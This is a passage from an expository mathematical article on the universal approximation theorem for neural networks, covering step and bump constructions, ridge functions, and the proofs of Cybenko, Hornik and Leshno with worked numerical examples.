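At x = 0.95 the logistic unit has reached only half its full height, so the error is 0.046, half the height of the last jump, instead of 0 with the step. Just before the step, the logistic version is more accurate because it has already begun to rise. Its largest error is still 0.0975, at x = 1.

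Hornik and colleagues use the same idea in their Lemma A.2, where the target is itself a squashing function. Let F be a continuous squashing function and Ψ any squashing function, possibly with jumps. Then for every ε > 0, some finite sum of shifted and rescaled copies of Ψ stays within ε of F on the entire real line. The earlier limitation does not apply here because F levels off at both ends, as the sum does.

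The proof divides the rise of F by height. It takes a whole number Q with 1/Q < ε/2. For j from 1 to Q − 1, r_j is the last point at which F equals j/Q, and r_Q is the point where F reaches 1 − 1/(2Q). The sum has Q − 1 pieces, each of height 1/Q. The weight and bias of piece j make it rise from nearly 0 to nearly its full height between r_j and r_{j+1}. If F is the logistic function and Q = 4, the points are −1.10, 0, 1.10 and 1.95, and the sum has three pieces of height ¼. For ε = 0.1, we can take Q = 21, which gives twenty pieces.

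Between r_j and r_{j+1}, the first j − 1 pieces are almost completely on and the pieces after number j are almost completely off. Piece j may be anywhere in between, whether Ψ rises smoothly or jumps, but it contributes at most 1/Q to the sum. F also changes by at most 1/Q over this interval, so the sum and F differ by at most about 2/Q. The lemma requires only that each piece be small and finish its rise before the next one starts, so Ψ need not closely resemble a step, and no convergence at the jump is needed.

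### A recipe with numbers

Costarelli and Spigler (2013), in *Constructive Approximation by Superposition of Sigmoidal Functions*, worked out such constructions for general sigmoidal functions. Bryant, Woodcock and Foster (2025), in *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function and Formal Proof of the Universal Approximation Theorem*, then had a computer check the version for one input, using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a proof only if every inference is valid. Their theorem covers every bounded sigmoidal σ and every continuous f on an interval from a to b. The network is

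G(x) = f(a) σ(w(x − x₀)) + Σ [f(x_k) − f(x_{k−1})] σ(w(x − x_k)), summed over k = 2, …, N + 1,

where the points x₁ = a, x₂, …, x_{N+1} = b are evenly spaced and x₀ is one further step to the left of a. The extra point solves a small problem at the edge. A logistic unit placed at a itself would output only ½ there, and the network would start at f(a)/2. One step further left, the unit is already almost fully on when x reaches a.

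The proof compares G with an intermediate function in which all distant units are exactly 0 or 1 and only the two units nearest to x keep their true values. The difference between G and this function is the error from distant units, and a large w controls it. The difference between this function and f depends on how much f changes over neighbouring steps, and a large N controls that. For a target with Lipschitz constant L the recipe is explicit:

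- Set η = ε/(M + 2S + 2), where M is the largest value of |f| and S the largest value of |σ|, which is 1 for the logistic function.
- Choose N larger than 3, 2L(b − a)/η and 1/η.
- For logistic units, take w = N ln(N − 1)/(b − a), which puts every unit at least one step away from x within 1/N of its limit.

Bryant and colleagues apply this recipe to f(x) = |x − 0.3| + 0.3 sin(6πx) + 0.2x(1 − x) on [0, 1], with a tolerance of 0.01. M is at most 1.05 and L is about 6.855, so η ≈ 0.00198. The recipe gives w ≈ 61,237 and N = 6,925, which means 6,926 hidden units.

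They object to the common remark that the universal approximation theorem shows only that a network exists, not how many units it needs. The remark is true of Cybenko's proof, but a constructive proof does give a sufficient number, as long as one has a bound on how fast the target changes. They acknowledge that this number is not the smallest possible. For the same target and tolerance, the staircase theorem needs only 6.855/0.01, or 686, threshold units. Logistic units do not require more. Goebbels cites a bound by Debao for every bounded sigmoidal function, which states that on the interval from 0 to 1, n units can bring the error down to S times the largest change in f between inputs at most 1/n apart. With n = 686 and S = 1, this is just under 0.01. The recipe uses about ten times as many units because its estimates are cautious, not because it replaces steps with sigmoids.

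The checked proof is about 1,350 lines long, and about two thirds of it concerns the two error bounds. Much of this length comes from special cases that a written proof would skip. For example, when σ is the threshold function, the outputs of the distant units are exactly 0 or 1 rather than just close to these values. All the terms in a sum of errors may then be zero, so a term-by-term argument that one sum is strictly smaller than another fails.

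### Nielsen's bumps

Nielsen builds the approximation from bumps instead of a staircase. Two steep units with step positions s₁ < s₂ and output weights h and −h produce a function that is about h between s₁ and s₂ and about 0 elsewhere. The first unit adds h once the input passes s₁, and the second cancels it once the input passes s₂. He uses N such pairs to cover the interval from 0 to 1 with adjacent bumps and sets each height separately. He describes the result as a lookup table, in which the network outputs the height stored for the subinterval that contains x.

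His example is the wavy function

f(x) = 0.2 + 0.4x² + 0.3x sin(15x) + 0.05 cos(50x).

With five bumps, each as high as the target f at the middle of its subinterval, the heights are 0.25, 0.11, 0.49, 0.17 and 0.77. The approximation is coarse, and just to the right of 0.8 the network outputs 0.77 where the target is 0.29. The slope of f is at most 8.1 in absolute value, so by the staircase theorem 81 units are enough for a tolerance of 0.1.

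Nielsen's networks also apply σ at the output, unlike the networks in the 1989 theorems. He therefore makes the sum of bumps approximate σ⁻¹(f(x)) instead of f(x), where σ⁻¹(y) = ln(y/(1 − y)) undoes the logistic function. To output 0.77, the network needs a sum of 1.21, and to output 0.11 it needs −2.09. In the interactive version, readers adjust the heights of the five bumps until the sum's average deviation from σ⁻¹(f(x)) is 0.40 or less.

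Because the hidden units are not exact steps, the argument fails in a narrow interval around each step position. Nielsen calls these intervals "windows of failure". Larger weights narrow them but never eliminate them. Nielsen reduces the error there by using two sets of bumps, each approximating half of the target, with the second set shifted sideways by half a bump. An input in a failure window of one set is then outside the windows of the other, so the error is about half as large. With M shifted sets, each approximating 1/M of the target, the error in the windows shrinks by a factor of about M.

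For one input, and for a fine enough table, the repair turns out to be unnecessary. Let bump i end at s_i, where bump i + 1 begins, and let all units have the same weight w. The two units at s_i together contribute

−h_i σ(w(x − s_i)) + h_{i+1} σ(w(x − s_i)) = (h_{i+1} − h_i) σ(w(x − s_i)).

This is a single unit, and the equality is exact for every σ and every w. The falling edge of one bump cancels against the rising edge of the next, and what remains is one step of height h_{i+1} − h_i. In Nielsen's example ten units become six:

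| Step position | Output weights of the bumps | Output weight after merging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | −0.25 and 0.11 | −0.14 |
| 0.4 | −0.11 and 0.49 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | −0.49 and 0.17 | −0.32 |
| 0.8 | −0.17 and 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 1 | −0.77 | −0.77 |

The lookup table is thus the same staircase. Inside a window, the network's output passes from h_i to h_{i+1} without dropping towards zero between the two bumps. Since neighbouring entries in a fine table of a continuous function are nearly equal, the output stays close to the target throughout. The overlapping copies also form a staircase, with M times as many steps, each about 1/M as high, so the repair makes the steps smaller.

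The cancellation depends on the two edges sharing a position and weight. If the falling edge had weight w and the rising edge only w/2, two neighbouring bumps of equal height h would leave a dip and a bulge of 0.15h around s_i, however fine the table. The cancellation also fails at the two ends of the interval, where a bump has no neighbour. At x = 0 the first unit outputs ½, so the network gives 0.125 instead of 0.25, and at x = 1 it gives about 0.38 instead of 0.77. Refining the table does not remove these errors. As in the checked proof, the remedy is to move the first step to the left of 0 and leave out the last unit. The problem is more serious with two inputs, because gaps open at the corners where four of Nielsen's rectangular towers meet.

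### Gentle slopes

The staircase proves that sigmoids can approximate any continuous function of one variable, but it is a poor description of how a network does this well. Steps have the wrong slope almost everywhere. In the logistic staircase for x² above, the output is nearly flat between steps and has a slope of about 23 at x = 0.95, where the target's slope is 1.9. The theorem allows this because it limits only the difference between the output and the target, not the difference between their slopes. The staircase also relies on very steep units, which are hard to train by gradient descent because they respond to small changes in their weights only inside the window. Both problems can be avoided. Costarelli and Spigler, for example, give constructions that approximate a function and its derivatives at the same time.

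Treating a sigmoid as a step also wastes the part in the middle where it rises. Goebbels writes out the alternative for the cut function c, whose rising part is a straight line. Give each unit a slope just gentle enough that it finishes rising where the next one starts, and the sum joins the chosen points on the target by straight lines. For x², the two units in

0.25 c(2x − 0.5) + 0.75 c(2x − 1.5)

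join the points at 0, ½ and 1. The largest error is 0.0625, at x = 0.25 and again at x = 0.75. The twenty-unit staircase, with its largest error of 0.0975, is worse. No staircase with n treads can have an error below R/(2n) for a continuous target whose values span a range R, so doubling the number of steps at best halves the error. For a smooth target, doubling the number of straight pieces divides the error by about four.

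## Why several inputs are harder than one

With one input, two steps mark off an interval, so a sum of steps can serve as a lookup table. With two inputs, the table has to mark off small patches of the plane. A single hidden unit cannot mark off a patch, because its step runs in a straight line across the whole region.

### Cliffs and ridge functions

A hidden unit with inputs x and y computes σ(w₁x + w₂y + b). Its output depends only on w₁x + w₂y, so it stays the same along every line where that sum is constant. If the weights are large, the output forms a cliff, with values near 0 on one side of the line w₁x + w₂y + b = 0 and near 1 on the other. For example, the unit σ(600x + 800y − 700) has its cliff along 0.6x + 0.8y = 0.7, which crosses the unit square from (0, 0.875) to (1, 0.125). Changing the weights turns the cliff and changing the bias shifts it, but the cliff always extends along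 the whole line.

A hidden unit with several inputs is a ridge function, which has the form g(a·x) for a fixed direction a and a function g of one variable. Pinkus (1997), in *Approximating By Ridge Functions*, traces the name to a 1975 paper by Logan and Shepp on tomography, the reconstruction of an object from X-ray measurements. Older books on differential equations call these functions plane waves. A one-hidden-layer network of width N is a sum of N ridge functions whatever its activation function, so it cannot approximate a target function better than the best such sum.

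### Towers and the second hidden layer

In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen first sets the weight on y to 0 and makes a bump in x, with height h, between x = 0.3 and x = 0.7. With two inputs, this bump is a long wall across the input square. Two more units make a wall in the other direction, say between y = 0.3 and y = 0.7. Nielsen wanted a tower that is 0 everywhere outside the central square where the walls cross, but the sum of the two walls is 2h on that square, h on the four arms of the cross, and 0 only in the corners.

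To remove the plateau, he feeds the sum into another unit with its threshold at 3h/2, halfway between the plateau and the top. For h = 10 this unit computes σ(sum − 15), which is 0.993 on the tower, 0.007 on the plateau and about 3 × 10⁻⁷ in the corners. With m inputs, the tower has height mh and the highest plateau has height (m − 1)h, so the threshold becomes (m − ½)h. A weighted sum of many such towers approximates the target.

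The unit that applies the threshold is in a second hidden layer, like the one Lapedes and Farber used to make bumps. Nielsen's visual proof for several inputs therefore uses two hidden layers, as he acknowledges at the start of the chapter, so it proves less than the 1989 theorems, which need only one.

Nielsen's construction also leaves holes. At a corner where four towers meet, every wall is at half its height, so each tower's sum is h/2 + h/2 = h. This is below the threshold, so all four second-layer units stay off. With h = 10, the network outputs only about 2.7% of the right value there, even if all four towers should have the same height. Larger weights in the first layer make the hole smaller but do not fill it. Nielsen's overlapping copies, which were unnecessary with one input, help here because the holes of one copy fall inside the towers of the others.

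A single hidden layer of threshold units cannot make a rectangular tower, however many units it has. Suppose the target is 1 on the central square and 0 on the rest of the unit square, and let e be the network's largest error. The target drops by 1 across the tower's edge at x = 0.7, so the output must drop by at least 1 − 2e there. Farther up the same line, beyond the tower's corner, the target is 0 on both sides, so the output can change by at most 2e. The output's jump across a line has the same height along the whole line, so 1 − 2e ≤ 2e, which gives e ≥ ¼. Nielsen's cross with h = ½, lowered by ¼, has an error of exactly ¼ everywhere, so no network of this kind can do better. The theorems allow this because the target is discontinuous.

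Pinkus notes that, with two or more inputs, a one-hidden-layer network that is zero outside some bounded region is zero everywhere, whatever its activation function. With a second hidden layer, threshold units can represent any convex polygon exactly. The first layer has one unit for each side, and one unit in the second layer switches on only if all of them are on.

### Circular towers

Nielsen leaves the proof for one hidden layer as a problem. His hint for two inputs is to make steps in every direction, add them up into a circular tower, and build any function from such towers. Making the steps is easy, since the weights w cos θ and w sin θ turn a step to any angle θ.

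For the second part, we can build a wall of height 1/K and width 2a in each of K evenly spread directions, all centred on the same point. Every wall covers the disc of radius a, so the sum is 1 there. If K is large, a point at distance r > a from the centre lies on a fraction (2/π) arcsin(a/r) of the walls, which is a third at r = 2a and 13% at r = 5a. Nielsen's cross is the case K = 2, where the sum is ½ along the arms. With more directions, the sum outside the disc falls gradually with distance but never reaches zero.

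Ito (1991), in *Representation of Functions by Superpositions of a Step or Sigmoid Function*, shows how to cancel the skirt of a ball-shaped tower with three inputs. The walls are now slabs between parallel planes, and the skirt has height a/r at distance r from the centre. Every point outside the ball lies on the faces of some slabs, but no point inside it does, so lowering the sum along the faces removes the skirt without changing the tower. Ito's formula uses infinitely thin corrections, but strips of finite width also work. If the function for each direction equals −a/d in a strip of width d just outside each face, the average over all directions is 1 up to distance a from the centre, falls continuously to 0 between a and a + d, and stays 0 beyond. Each direction takes four steps, and a finite number of directions approximates the average.

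The same cancellation works with two inputs, except that the ditch has a long tail. At distance u > a from the middle of a wall, the profile has to be 1 − u/√(u² − a²). For the last part of the hint, one can overlap many small circular towers, each with a height proportional to the target at its centre. Their sum is close to a local average of the target, which is close to the target itself if the target is continuous.

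### The proof by cosines

Hornik and colleagues do not use towers. They start from a larger family of networks, which may multiply the outputs of several hidden units before adding the results. Products make towers trivial, because an x-bump times a y-bump is zero wherever either of them is. They also make it possible to apply the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. It concerns a family of continuous functions on a compact set and has three conditions:

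- Sums, products and constant multiples of functions in the family also belong to the family.
- For any two different points, some function in the family takes different values at them.
- At every point, some function in the family is not zero.

Under these conditions the family is dense in the continuous functions, with closeness measured by the largest error. Polynomials are the classic example. Weighted sums of cos(kx) for k = 0, 1, 2, … on the interval from −π to π show why the second condition is needed. They satisfy the other two conditions, but each sum has the same value at x and −x, so none comes close to the function x.

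Hutter sketches the proof in *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory*. Polynomials can approximate √t on [0, 1], so the family can approximate |g| = √(g²) for any of its members g. It can then approximate the larger of two members g and k, which is (g + k + |g − k|)/2, and similarly the smaller. For a target f and any two points p and q, the conditions provide a member that equals f at both. With p fixed, each q gives one such function, which is at most slightly above f near q. Because the set is compact, finitely many such neighbourhoods cover it. Taking the smallest of the corresponding functions at each point gives a function that is nowhere much above f and still equals f at p. The last step is to build such a function for each of finitely many points p and take the largest at each point. With enough points p, the result is nowhere much below f either.

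Hornik and colleagues apply the theorem to sums of products of cosines, where each cosine has the form cos(w·x + b). The first condition holds because adding or multiplying two such sums gives another sum of the same kind. The second holds because, for any two different points, some w and b make w·x + b equal 0 at one point and π at the other, so the cosine takes the values 1 and −1. The third holds because setting w and b to 0 gives the constant cos(0) = 1. Sums of products of cosines can therefore approximate every continuous function on a compact set.

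The next step removes the products, using the identity

cos a cos b = ½[cos(a + b) + cos(a − b)].

The product cos a cos b equals ½cos(a + b) + ½cos(a − b). (The published proof omits the ½ and has a minus sign between the cosines, which fails at a = b = 0, but this does not affect the argument.) If a and b are weighted sums of the inputs plus a constant, so are a + b and a − b. For example, cos(πx) cos(πy), which rises and falls in a chequerboard pattern, equals ½cos(π(x + y)) + ½cos(π(x − y)), the sum of two sets of parallel diagonal waves. Applying the identity repeatedly turns a product of any number of cosines into a sum of cosines. This property does not hold for activation functions in general. The product of two threshold units, for instance, can mark off a quarter of the plane, which no sum of threshold units can do.

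Each term of the remaining sum Σ β_j cos(w_j·x + b_j) varies in only one direction. On a compact set, u = w_j·x + b_j stays within a bounded interval, where a staircase of squashing functions approximates cos u as closely as desired. Each step σ(λu + c) in this staircase equals σ(λw_j·x + λb_j + c), which is an ordinary hidden unit. If every staircase is within ε/Σ|β_j| of its cosine, the whole network is within ε of the sum.

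Pinkus calls this proof "somewhat circuitous" and states the principle behind it separately. If the hidden units can approximate every continuous function of one variable, and sums of ridge functions can approximate every continuous function of n variables, then one-hidden-layer networks can approximate every continuous function of n variables. The step-function idea justifies the first premise. The usual intuitive explanation leaves out the second, which doesn't involve steps.

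### The product xy

The function xy on the unit square is simple enough to work out by hand. Squares allow the same exchange of a product for a sum as cosines do:

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4.

Suppose x and y each run from 0 to 1. Let u = x + y, which runs from 0 to 2, and v = x − y, which runs from −1 to 1. Then xy = u²/4 − v²/4, a difference of two ridge functions. To approximate xy to within 0.1, it is enough to approximate each one to within 0.05. The slope of u²/4 is at most 1, so steps 0.05 apart are enough, which takes 2/0.05 = 40 steps. The slope of v²/4 is at most ½ in size, so its steps can be 0.1 apart, which takes 2/0.1 = 20. So 60 threshold units in one hidden layer are enough.

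At x = 0.62 and y = 0.47, for example, u = 1.09 and v = 0.15. The last steps below these values are at u = 1.05 and v = 0.1, so the network outputs 1.05²/4 − 0.1²/4 ≈ 0.273, while the true product is 0.291. The largest error over the square is about 0.074, near the point (0.1, 1).

A lookup table on a grid needs many more entries. If each square cell stores the value at its lower left corner, the error near (1, 1) is almost twice the cell's side, so the side must be about 0.05, which gives 400 cells. Storing middle values reduces this to 100 cells, but it also reduces the two staircases to 30 units. In Nielsen's construction, every cell also needs its own unit in the second hidden layer.

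Each of the sixty units contributes a diagonal step across the whole square, so no unit handles a particular patch, and the output is right only because the two sets of steps add up correctly at every point. Steps parallel to the axes could not approximate xy closely, however many there were, because their sum has the form g(x) + k(y). For any function of that form, the values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as those at (0, 1) and (1, 0). For xy these sums are 1 and 0, so the error is at least ¼ at one of the corners.

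### How many directions a target needs

The product xy is unusual in needing only two directions. A ridge function is constant along parallel lines, so its derivative along those lines is zero. According to Pinkus, a function of two variables is a sum of r ridge functions with given directions exactly when taking the r corresponding derivatives, one after another, gives zero. For the directions of x + y and x − y, the two derivatives combine to ∂²/∂x² − ∂²/∂y², which gives zero when applied to xy.

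It is not zero for x²y², which takes four directions:

x²y² = [(x + y)⁴ + (x − y)⁴ − 2x⁴ − 2y⁴]/12.

The function x²y² cannot be written as a sum of three functions that each depend on only one weighted sum of x and y. Each such function is constant along some direction, so differentiating once along each of the three directions would reduce their sum to zero. The only third-order combinations that reduce x²y² to zero are those of ∂³/∂x³ and ∂³/∂y³, and none of them splits into derivatives in three different directions. No finite number of such functions adds up to e^(xy), because repeated differentiation always gives e^(xy) times a nonzero polynomial.

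Approximation is less demanding than exact representation. Any k + 1 different directions are enough to represent every polynomial of degree k in two variables. On the unit square, the polynomial 1 + xy + (xy)²/2 + (xy)³/6 stays within 0.052 of e^(xy). It has degree 6, so seven directions are enough to approximate e^(xy) this closely. With this method, a smaller error requires a polynomial of higher degree and therefore more directions.

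Pinkus also reports a 1961 theorem by Vostrecov and Kreines that determines which sets of directions suffice for every continuous target. A set suffices unless some nonzero polynomial whose terms all have the same degree is zero on every direction in the set. With two inputs, a set therefore suffices exactly when it is infinite. With three inputs, even an infinite set can fail. For example, the horizontal directions are not enough, because the polynomial z is zero on all of them.

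### Adding up cliffs in all directions

The Radon transform gives a general way to find the ridge functions. It consists of the integrals of a function f over every line in the plane, every plane in space, or the corresponding flat surfaces in higher dimensions. A CT scanner measures such integrals along lines, and the inverse transform reconstructs the image from them. The inverse transform first filters the integrals for each direction a to obtain a function h_a of one variable. With three inputs, this filtering means taking a second derivative. It then adds up the ridge functions h_a(a·x) over all directions.

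For example, a plane at distance t from the centre of the ball-shaped tower cuts the ball in a disc of area π(a² − t²), where a is now the radius of the ball. The second derivative of this area is −2π inside the ball, with upward spikes at t = ±a. Dividing it by −2π gives the slab and its infinitely thin ditches.

Carroll and Dickinson, in *Construction of Neural Nets Using the Radon Transform*, turn the formula into a network. They keep finitely many directions and approximate each h_a by a sum of sigmoids, so the hidden layer has one block of units per direction. Their theorem covers every square-integrable function on a bounded region, with error measured as the average squared error. Ito uses the same formula to prove uniform approximation. He writes a smooth, rapidly decaying target as an exact integral of steps over all directions and positions, then replaces the integral with a finite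 sum. For continuous, rapidly decaying targets, the largest error can be made as small as desired over the whole space, not only on a compact set.

Carroll and Dickinson test their method on a smooth version of three-variable parity, a function with peaks of +1 and −1 at alternate corners of a cube. They use nine directions, five of which contribute nothing by symmetry. Each of the other four gets three sigmoids, for 12 hidden units in total. The output has the correct sign in every octant of the cube. Its mean squared error is 0.013, about a tenth of the mean square of the target. Replacing the sums of sigmoids with the exact functions h_a lowers the error only to 0.011, so most of the error comes from having so few directions.

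## Cybenko's proof, and which activation functions work

The proofs described so far build an approximation out of steps, cosines or ridge functions, whereas Cybenko's 1989 proof is by contradiction. It starts by assuming that there is a continuous function that the networks cannot approximate arbitrarily well. The shape of the activation function matters in only one lemma, and later authors extended the theorem to more activation functions by replacing that lemma.

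### The argument on three grid points

Suppose that only the inputs 0, ½ and 1 matter, so that a function is just a list of three values. The steps at 1, at ½ and at 0 are the lists (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). To find out whether weighted sums of these steps give every list, look for a list (c₁, c₂, c₃) that is perpendicular to all three, which means that multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives zero each time:

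- c₃ = 0
- c₂ + c₃ = 0
- c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0

The only solution is (0, 0, 0), so no nonzero list is perpendicular to all the weighted sums. If the sums filled only a plane or a line in three-dimensional space, such a list would exist. The sums therefore fill the whole space.

This argument shows that the weights exist without finding them. In this example they are easy to find, since the list (p, q, r) equals p(1, 1, 1) + (q − p)(0, 1, 1) + (r − q)(0, 0, 1).

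A nonzero perpendicular list also gives a lower bound on a family's error. Without the step at ½, the list (1, −1, 0) is perpendicular to the two remaining steps, so every weighted sum of them has equal values at 0 and ½. The target (0, 1, 0) differs by 1 between these inputs, so the errors there add up to at least 1, and one of them is at least ½.

### From a missed function to a signed measure

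On the unit cube there are infinitely many inputs, and a signed measure takes the place of the perpendicular list. A signed measure μ spreads positive and negative charge over the cube, with a finite total amount of charge when the signs are ignored. The integral ∫ h dμ multiplies the value of h at each place by the charge there and adds up the results. For a continuous function f and a network G with ∫ G dμ = 0,

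|∫ f dμ| = |∫ (f − G) dμ| ≤ (largest error of G) × (total amount of charge).

The corner argument for xy in the previous section has this form. It puts a charge of +1 at the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) of the unit square and −1 at the other two. Every function g(x) + k(y) has integral 0 against these charges, while xy has integral 1. The charges total 4, ignoring signs, and dividing 1 by 4 gives the error bound of ¼.

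Cybenko starts from the set S of all one-hidden-layer networks with a given continuous σ. Adding two networks or multiplying one by a constant gives another network, so S is a linear subspace of the continuous functions on the cube. The functions that these networks can approximate as closely as desired also form a subspace, the closure of S. Cybenko then supposes, for contradiction, that this closure does not contain every continuous function on the cube.

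By the Hahn–Banach theorem, there is then a nonzero bounded linear functional L that is zero on the whole closure. A linear functional assigns a number to each function and preserves sums and constant multiples, as the perpendicular list did. Bounded means that |L(h)| is at most a fixed multiple of the largest value of |h|.

By the Riesz representation theorem, every such functional on the continuous functions has the form L(h) = ∫ h dμ for some signed measure μ. Since L is zero on every network, it is zero on every single hidden unit:

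∫ σ(w·x + b) dμ = 0 for all weights w and all biases b.

Cybenko calls σ discriminatory if only the zero measure satisfies this condition. If σ is discriminatory, then μ = 0 and L is zero on every function, which contradicts the choice of L. This proves his Theorem 1, which states that networks with a continuous discriminatory activation function are dense in the continuous functions on the cube. The argument so far does not require σ to be sigmoidal.

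### Half-spaces, then waves

Cybenko's Lemma 1 states that every bounded measurable sigmoidal function is discriminatory. Its proof uses the sharpening limit from the one-input case. For any w, b, c and λ, the function σ(λ(w·x + b) + c) is a hidden unit, so its integral against μ is zero. As λ grows, the unit's output tends to 1 where w·x + b > 0 and to 0 where w·x + b < 0, and it stays at σ(c) where w·x + b = 0.

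By Lebesgue's bounded convergence theorem, this bounded pointwise convergence is enough for the integrals to converge as well. Let H be the half-space where w·x + b > 0 and P its boundary. Then

μ(H) + σ(c) μ(P) = 0 for every c.

Mukherjee and Talukdar finish this step by letting c go to −∞, which gives μ(H) = 0, and then to +∞, which gives μ(P) = 0. Every half-space therefore has zero net charge. On the three grid points, the corresponding sums were c₃, c₂ + c₃ and c₁ + c₂ + c₃.

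If all the charge were positive, the proof would be over, because some half-space contains the whole cube. With both signs present, positive and negative charge might cancel in every half-space. In the example with four charged corners, the charges do cancel in every half-space with a horizontal or vertical boundary, but the half-space x + y > 1.5 contains only the corner (1, 1), whose charge is 1.

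Cancellation can be ruled out in general by integrating functions that depend only on w·x, for a fixed w. A slab between two parallel planes is the difference of two half-spaces, so its net charge is zero, and every staircase in w·x therefore has integral zero against μ. On the cube, w·x is bounded, so staircases can approximate its sine and cosine as closely as desired. Hence ∫ cos(w·x) dμ = 0 and ∫ sin(w·x) dμ = 0 for every w. These integrals make up the Fourier transform of μ, and a finite measure whose Fourier transform is zero everywhere is itself zero.

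This last fact is related to the 1989 proof by cosines through the density of sums of sines and cosines in the continuous functions on the cube. Because of this density, a measure that gives zero for all sines and cosines gives zero for every continuous function. Cybenko remarks that his lemma uses the density implicitly. His proof uses steps to handle each direction separately, as in the one-input theorem, and the Fourier transform to combine the directions.

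Cybenko makes a small error in the step from slabs to waves, and Mukherjee and Talukdar repeat it. Both texts state that finite sums of interval steps can approximate every bounded measurable function with an arbitrarily small maximum error. This is false for a function that switches between 0 and 1 infinitely often near some point. The proof still works because it needs such approximations only for sines and cosines on a bounded interval.

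### Why the proof gives no width and no weights

The width a network needs depends on the target function f and the tolerance ε, but neither appears in Cybenko's proof, so the proof doesn't give a width. The measure μ can't be used to construct a network either, because the proof shows that no such nonzero measure exists. Cybenko wrote that he had "focused only on existence", and he suspected that most approximation problems would require "astronomical numbers of terms".

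The proof is short and adapts easily. To measure closeness by the average error, Cybenko replaces the signed measure with a bounded function h and the condition with ∫ σ(w·x + b) h(x) dx = 0. This version allows σ to have jumps, which the original does not, because a network with jumps is not in the space of continuous functions on which L is defined.

The same method also covers activation functions that are not sigmoidal. Cybenko shows that networks using any integrable σ with a nonzero total integral are dense in the sense of average error. One example is the bump e^(−t²), which tends to zero on both sides.

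### Bounded and nonconstant

In 1991, Hornik kept Cybenko's framework but proved a much stronger lemma, that every bounded nonconstant function is discriminatory. It follows that if σ is bounded and nonconstant, the networks are dense in L^p(μ) for every finite measure μ on the inputs, and that if σ is also continuous, they can uniformly approximate every continuous function on a compact set.

Hornik's Theorem 1, the L^p theorem, is misprinted with "unbounded" in place of "bounded". The abstract and the proof both assume a bounded activation function. The printed version is false, because σ(t) = t is unbounded and nonconstant, but networks that use it compute only linear functions plus a constant.

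Hornik's lemma does not require the activation function to have limits at ±∞, so it does not rely on sharpening the function into a step. Its condition holds for sin t, which only oscillates faster when sharpened, and for sin(t)/t, which tends to 0 as t → ±∞.

The proof begins with a measure μ for which every hidden unit has integral zero. Hornik projects μ onto a line and blurs it with a bell curve, which gives an ordinary integrable function h. The blurring loses no information, because the Fourier transform of a bell curve is never zero. The product of the activation function σ with h, or with any shifted or stretched copy of h, then has integral zero. A unit with w = 0 and σ(b) ≠ 0 is a nonzero constant, so μ has total mass zero, and therefore h also has integral zero.

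Suppose that h is not the zero function. By a theorem of harmonic analysis, weighted sums of shifted and stretched copies of h come as close as desired, in total absolute difference, to every integrable function with integral zero. One such function is 1 on some interval, −1 on another interval of the same length, and 0 elsewhere. So σ has the same average on any two intervals of equal length and is therefore constant except on a set of length zero. Hornik's condition excludes this, so h is zero. The projected charge is then zero in every direction, and the Fourier transform gives μ = 0 as before.

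Boundedness is sufficient but not necessary. Hornik points out that an unbounded activation function also works if some finite sum of its units is bounded and nonconstant. This covers the ReLU, since two of its units make a ramp from 0 to 1. The exponential function eᵗ also works, although no nonconstant sum of its units is bounded. Since eᵃeᵇ = eᵃ⁺ᵇ, the product of two exponential units is another exponential unit, so the Stone–Weierstrass theorem applies directly.

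Hornik concluded that the architecture, not the particular activation function, gives networks their potential as universal approximators. He added that activation functions will not all perform equally well on a given learning problem.

### Exactly the non-polynomials

In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) settled which activation functions work. For a continuous σ, the one-hidden-layer networks are dense in the continuous functions on every compact set if and only if σ is not a polynomial. The theorem also covers discontinuous σ, provided that σ is bounded on every bounded interval and that its discontinuities, together with their limit points, form a set of length zero. Some such condition is necessary because, as coauthor Pinkus notes, the criterion fails for arbitrary functions. Pinkus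 later found that work by the mathematician Laurent Schwartz from 1944 essentially contained the continuous case.

The failure of polynomials is easy to see with σ(z) = z² and one input. A hidden unit computes

(wx + b)² = w²x² + 2wbx + b²,

so a network of any width computes

(Σ α_j w_j²) x² + 2(Σ α_j w_j b_j) x + Σ α_j b_j².

With one input and the activation σ(x) = x², the network's output is a polynomial of degree at most 2. Weighted sums of the three units x², (x + 1)² and (x − 1)² give every such polynomial, so further units add nothing. In general, if σ is a polynomial of degree d, the network's output is a polynomial of degree at most d, whatever the number of inputs.

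A signed measure gives a lower bound on the error of z² networks, which compute only polynomials of degree at most 2. The measure with charges 1, −3, 3 and −1 at the inputs 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 gives every such polynomial an integral of zero. For x², the integral is 0 − 3/9 + 12/9 − 1 = 0. Suppose the target function connects the values 1, 0, 1 and 0 at these inputs with straight lines. Its integral is 1 + 3 = 4, and the absolute values of the charges add up to 8, so every z² network is wrong by at least 4/8 = ½ somewhere. The constant function ½ has a maximum error of exactly ½.

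The same activation function can work very well for other targets. By the identity from the previous section, two z² units represent the product xy exactly, while the sixty threshold units there left an error of 0.074. Universality is a property of the whole family of networks, so a universal activation function can still do worse than a non-universal one on a particular target.

The criterion also fits Cybenko's framework. *Regularization of Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2025) points out that every non-polynomial function is discriminatory. For continuous σ the converse holds too, because the four charges above generalize: for any polynomial σ, there is a nonzero measure against which σ(w·x + b) integrates to zero for every w and b.

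The biases are essential to the theorem. Leshno and colleagues consider σ(t) = sin t without them. Every unit sin(wx) is then an odd function, one that changes sign when x does, so no weighted sum of such units comes close to cos x on the interval from −1 to 1. Logistic units without biases also fail. Each is ½ plus an odd function, so every network G built from them satisfies G(1) + G(−1) = 2G(0). For the target x², the left side would be 2 and the right side 0, so the network's error is at least ½ at one of the points −1, 0 and 1.

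### Universality without steps

If sin t and eᵗ are as universal as the logistic sigmoid, steps cannot be the general explanation. Leshno and colleagues use a different construction, which works with small input weights instead of large ones. Take the logistic σ and the three-unit network

G(x) = [σ(1 + hx) − 2σ(1) + σ(1 − hx)] / (h²σ″(1)).

The middle unit has input weight 0 and bias 1. For small h, each of the other two units moves only a little way along the sigmoid near t = 1, where the curve is almost straight. The Taylor series of σ around 1 begins

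σ(1 ± hx) = σ(1) ± hxσ′(1) + ½h²x²σ″(1) ± …

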